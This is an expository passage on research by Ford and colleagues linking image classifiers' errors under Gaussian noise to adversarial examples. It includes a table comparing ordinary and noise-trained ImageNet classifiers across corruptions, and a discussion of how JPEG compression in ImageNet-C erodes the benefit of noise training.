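This limit is 0.23 when $s = 0.1$ and the error rate is 1%. The error rate would have to fall below about 3 in 10 million for the median distance to reach 0.5. A denoiser that only makes errors in noise rare therefore still leaves most noisy images close to an error.

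If the argument is right, a defence that moves errors further from clean images should also improve accuracy in noise. Ford and colleagues checked several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including Liao's feature-guided denoiser. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so testing in noise would have revealed their weakness without any attack.

The test is much less informative for a denoiser trained on Gaussian noise, which should pass because it learned that task. Under the theorem, many errors in noise imply nearby adversarial errors, but making few errors in noise does not rule them out. Yan's denoiser similarly produces good output on random noise but poor output on adversarially chosen noise.

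### Where corruptions and attacks part company

On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues found that training on noise and adversarial training both made a classifier more tolerant of noise and increased the distance from an image to the nearest error. Noise training improved noise tolerance more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. Mądry's adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception, because it resisted small perturbations better but was no more tolerant of noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the boundary of the network's error set being far from flat.

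Other corruptions fit the common-cause argument less well. The table gives the percent accuracy, averaged over the five severities, of an ordinary ImageNet classifier and one trained on Gaussian noise.

| Corruption | Ordinary classifier | Trained on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 66.4 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 39.4 |
| Pixelation | 42.8 | 51.8 |
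| Brightness | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Low contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 |

Training on noise greatly improved accuracy on other kinds of noise and somewhat improved it on images that had lost detail, but it reduced accuracy on images with fog or low contrast. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on low-contrast images in CIFAR-10, from 85.7% to 55.3% at the most severe loss of contrast. This is probably because both kinds of training teach a classifier to ignore faint variation, and objects in low-contrast images are faint. A denoiser trained with heavy noise could fail to preserve faint objects for the same reason, although these tests did not include one.

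A slight change to the noise can also remove most of the benefit of noise training. The figures in the table come from images that Ford and colleagues corrupted in memory. The published ImageNet-C files contain the same corruptions but use JPEG compression, which alters the noise slightly. On those files, the noise-trained classifier's advantage under Gaussian noise shrank from 27.2 points to 3.7. At the highest severity, its accuracy was 57% on the images corrupted in memory and 10% on the compressed files. The two versions are hard for a person to tell apart, and nobody had chosen the compression to cause errors.
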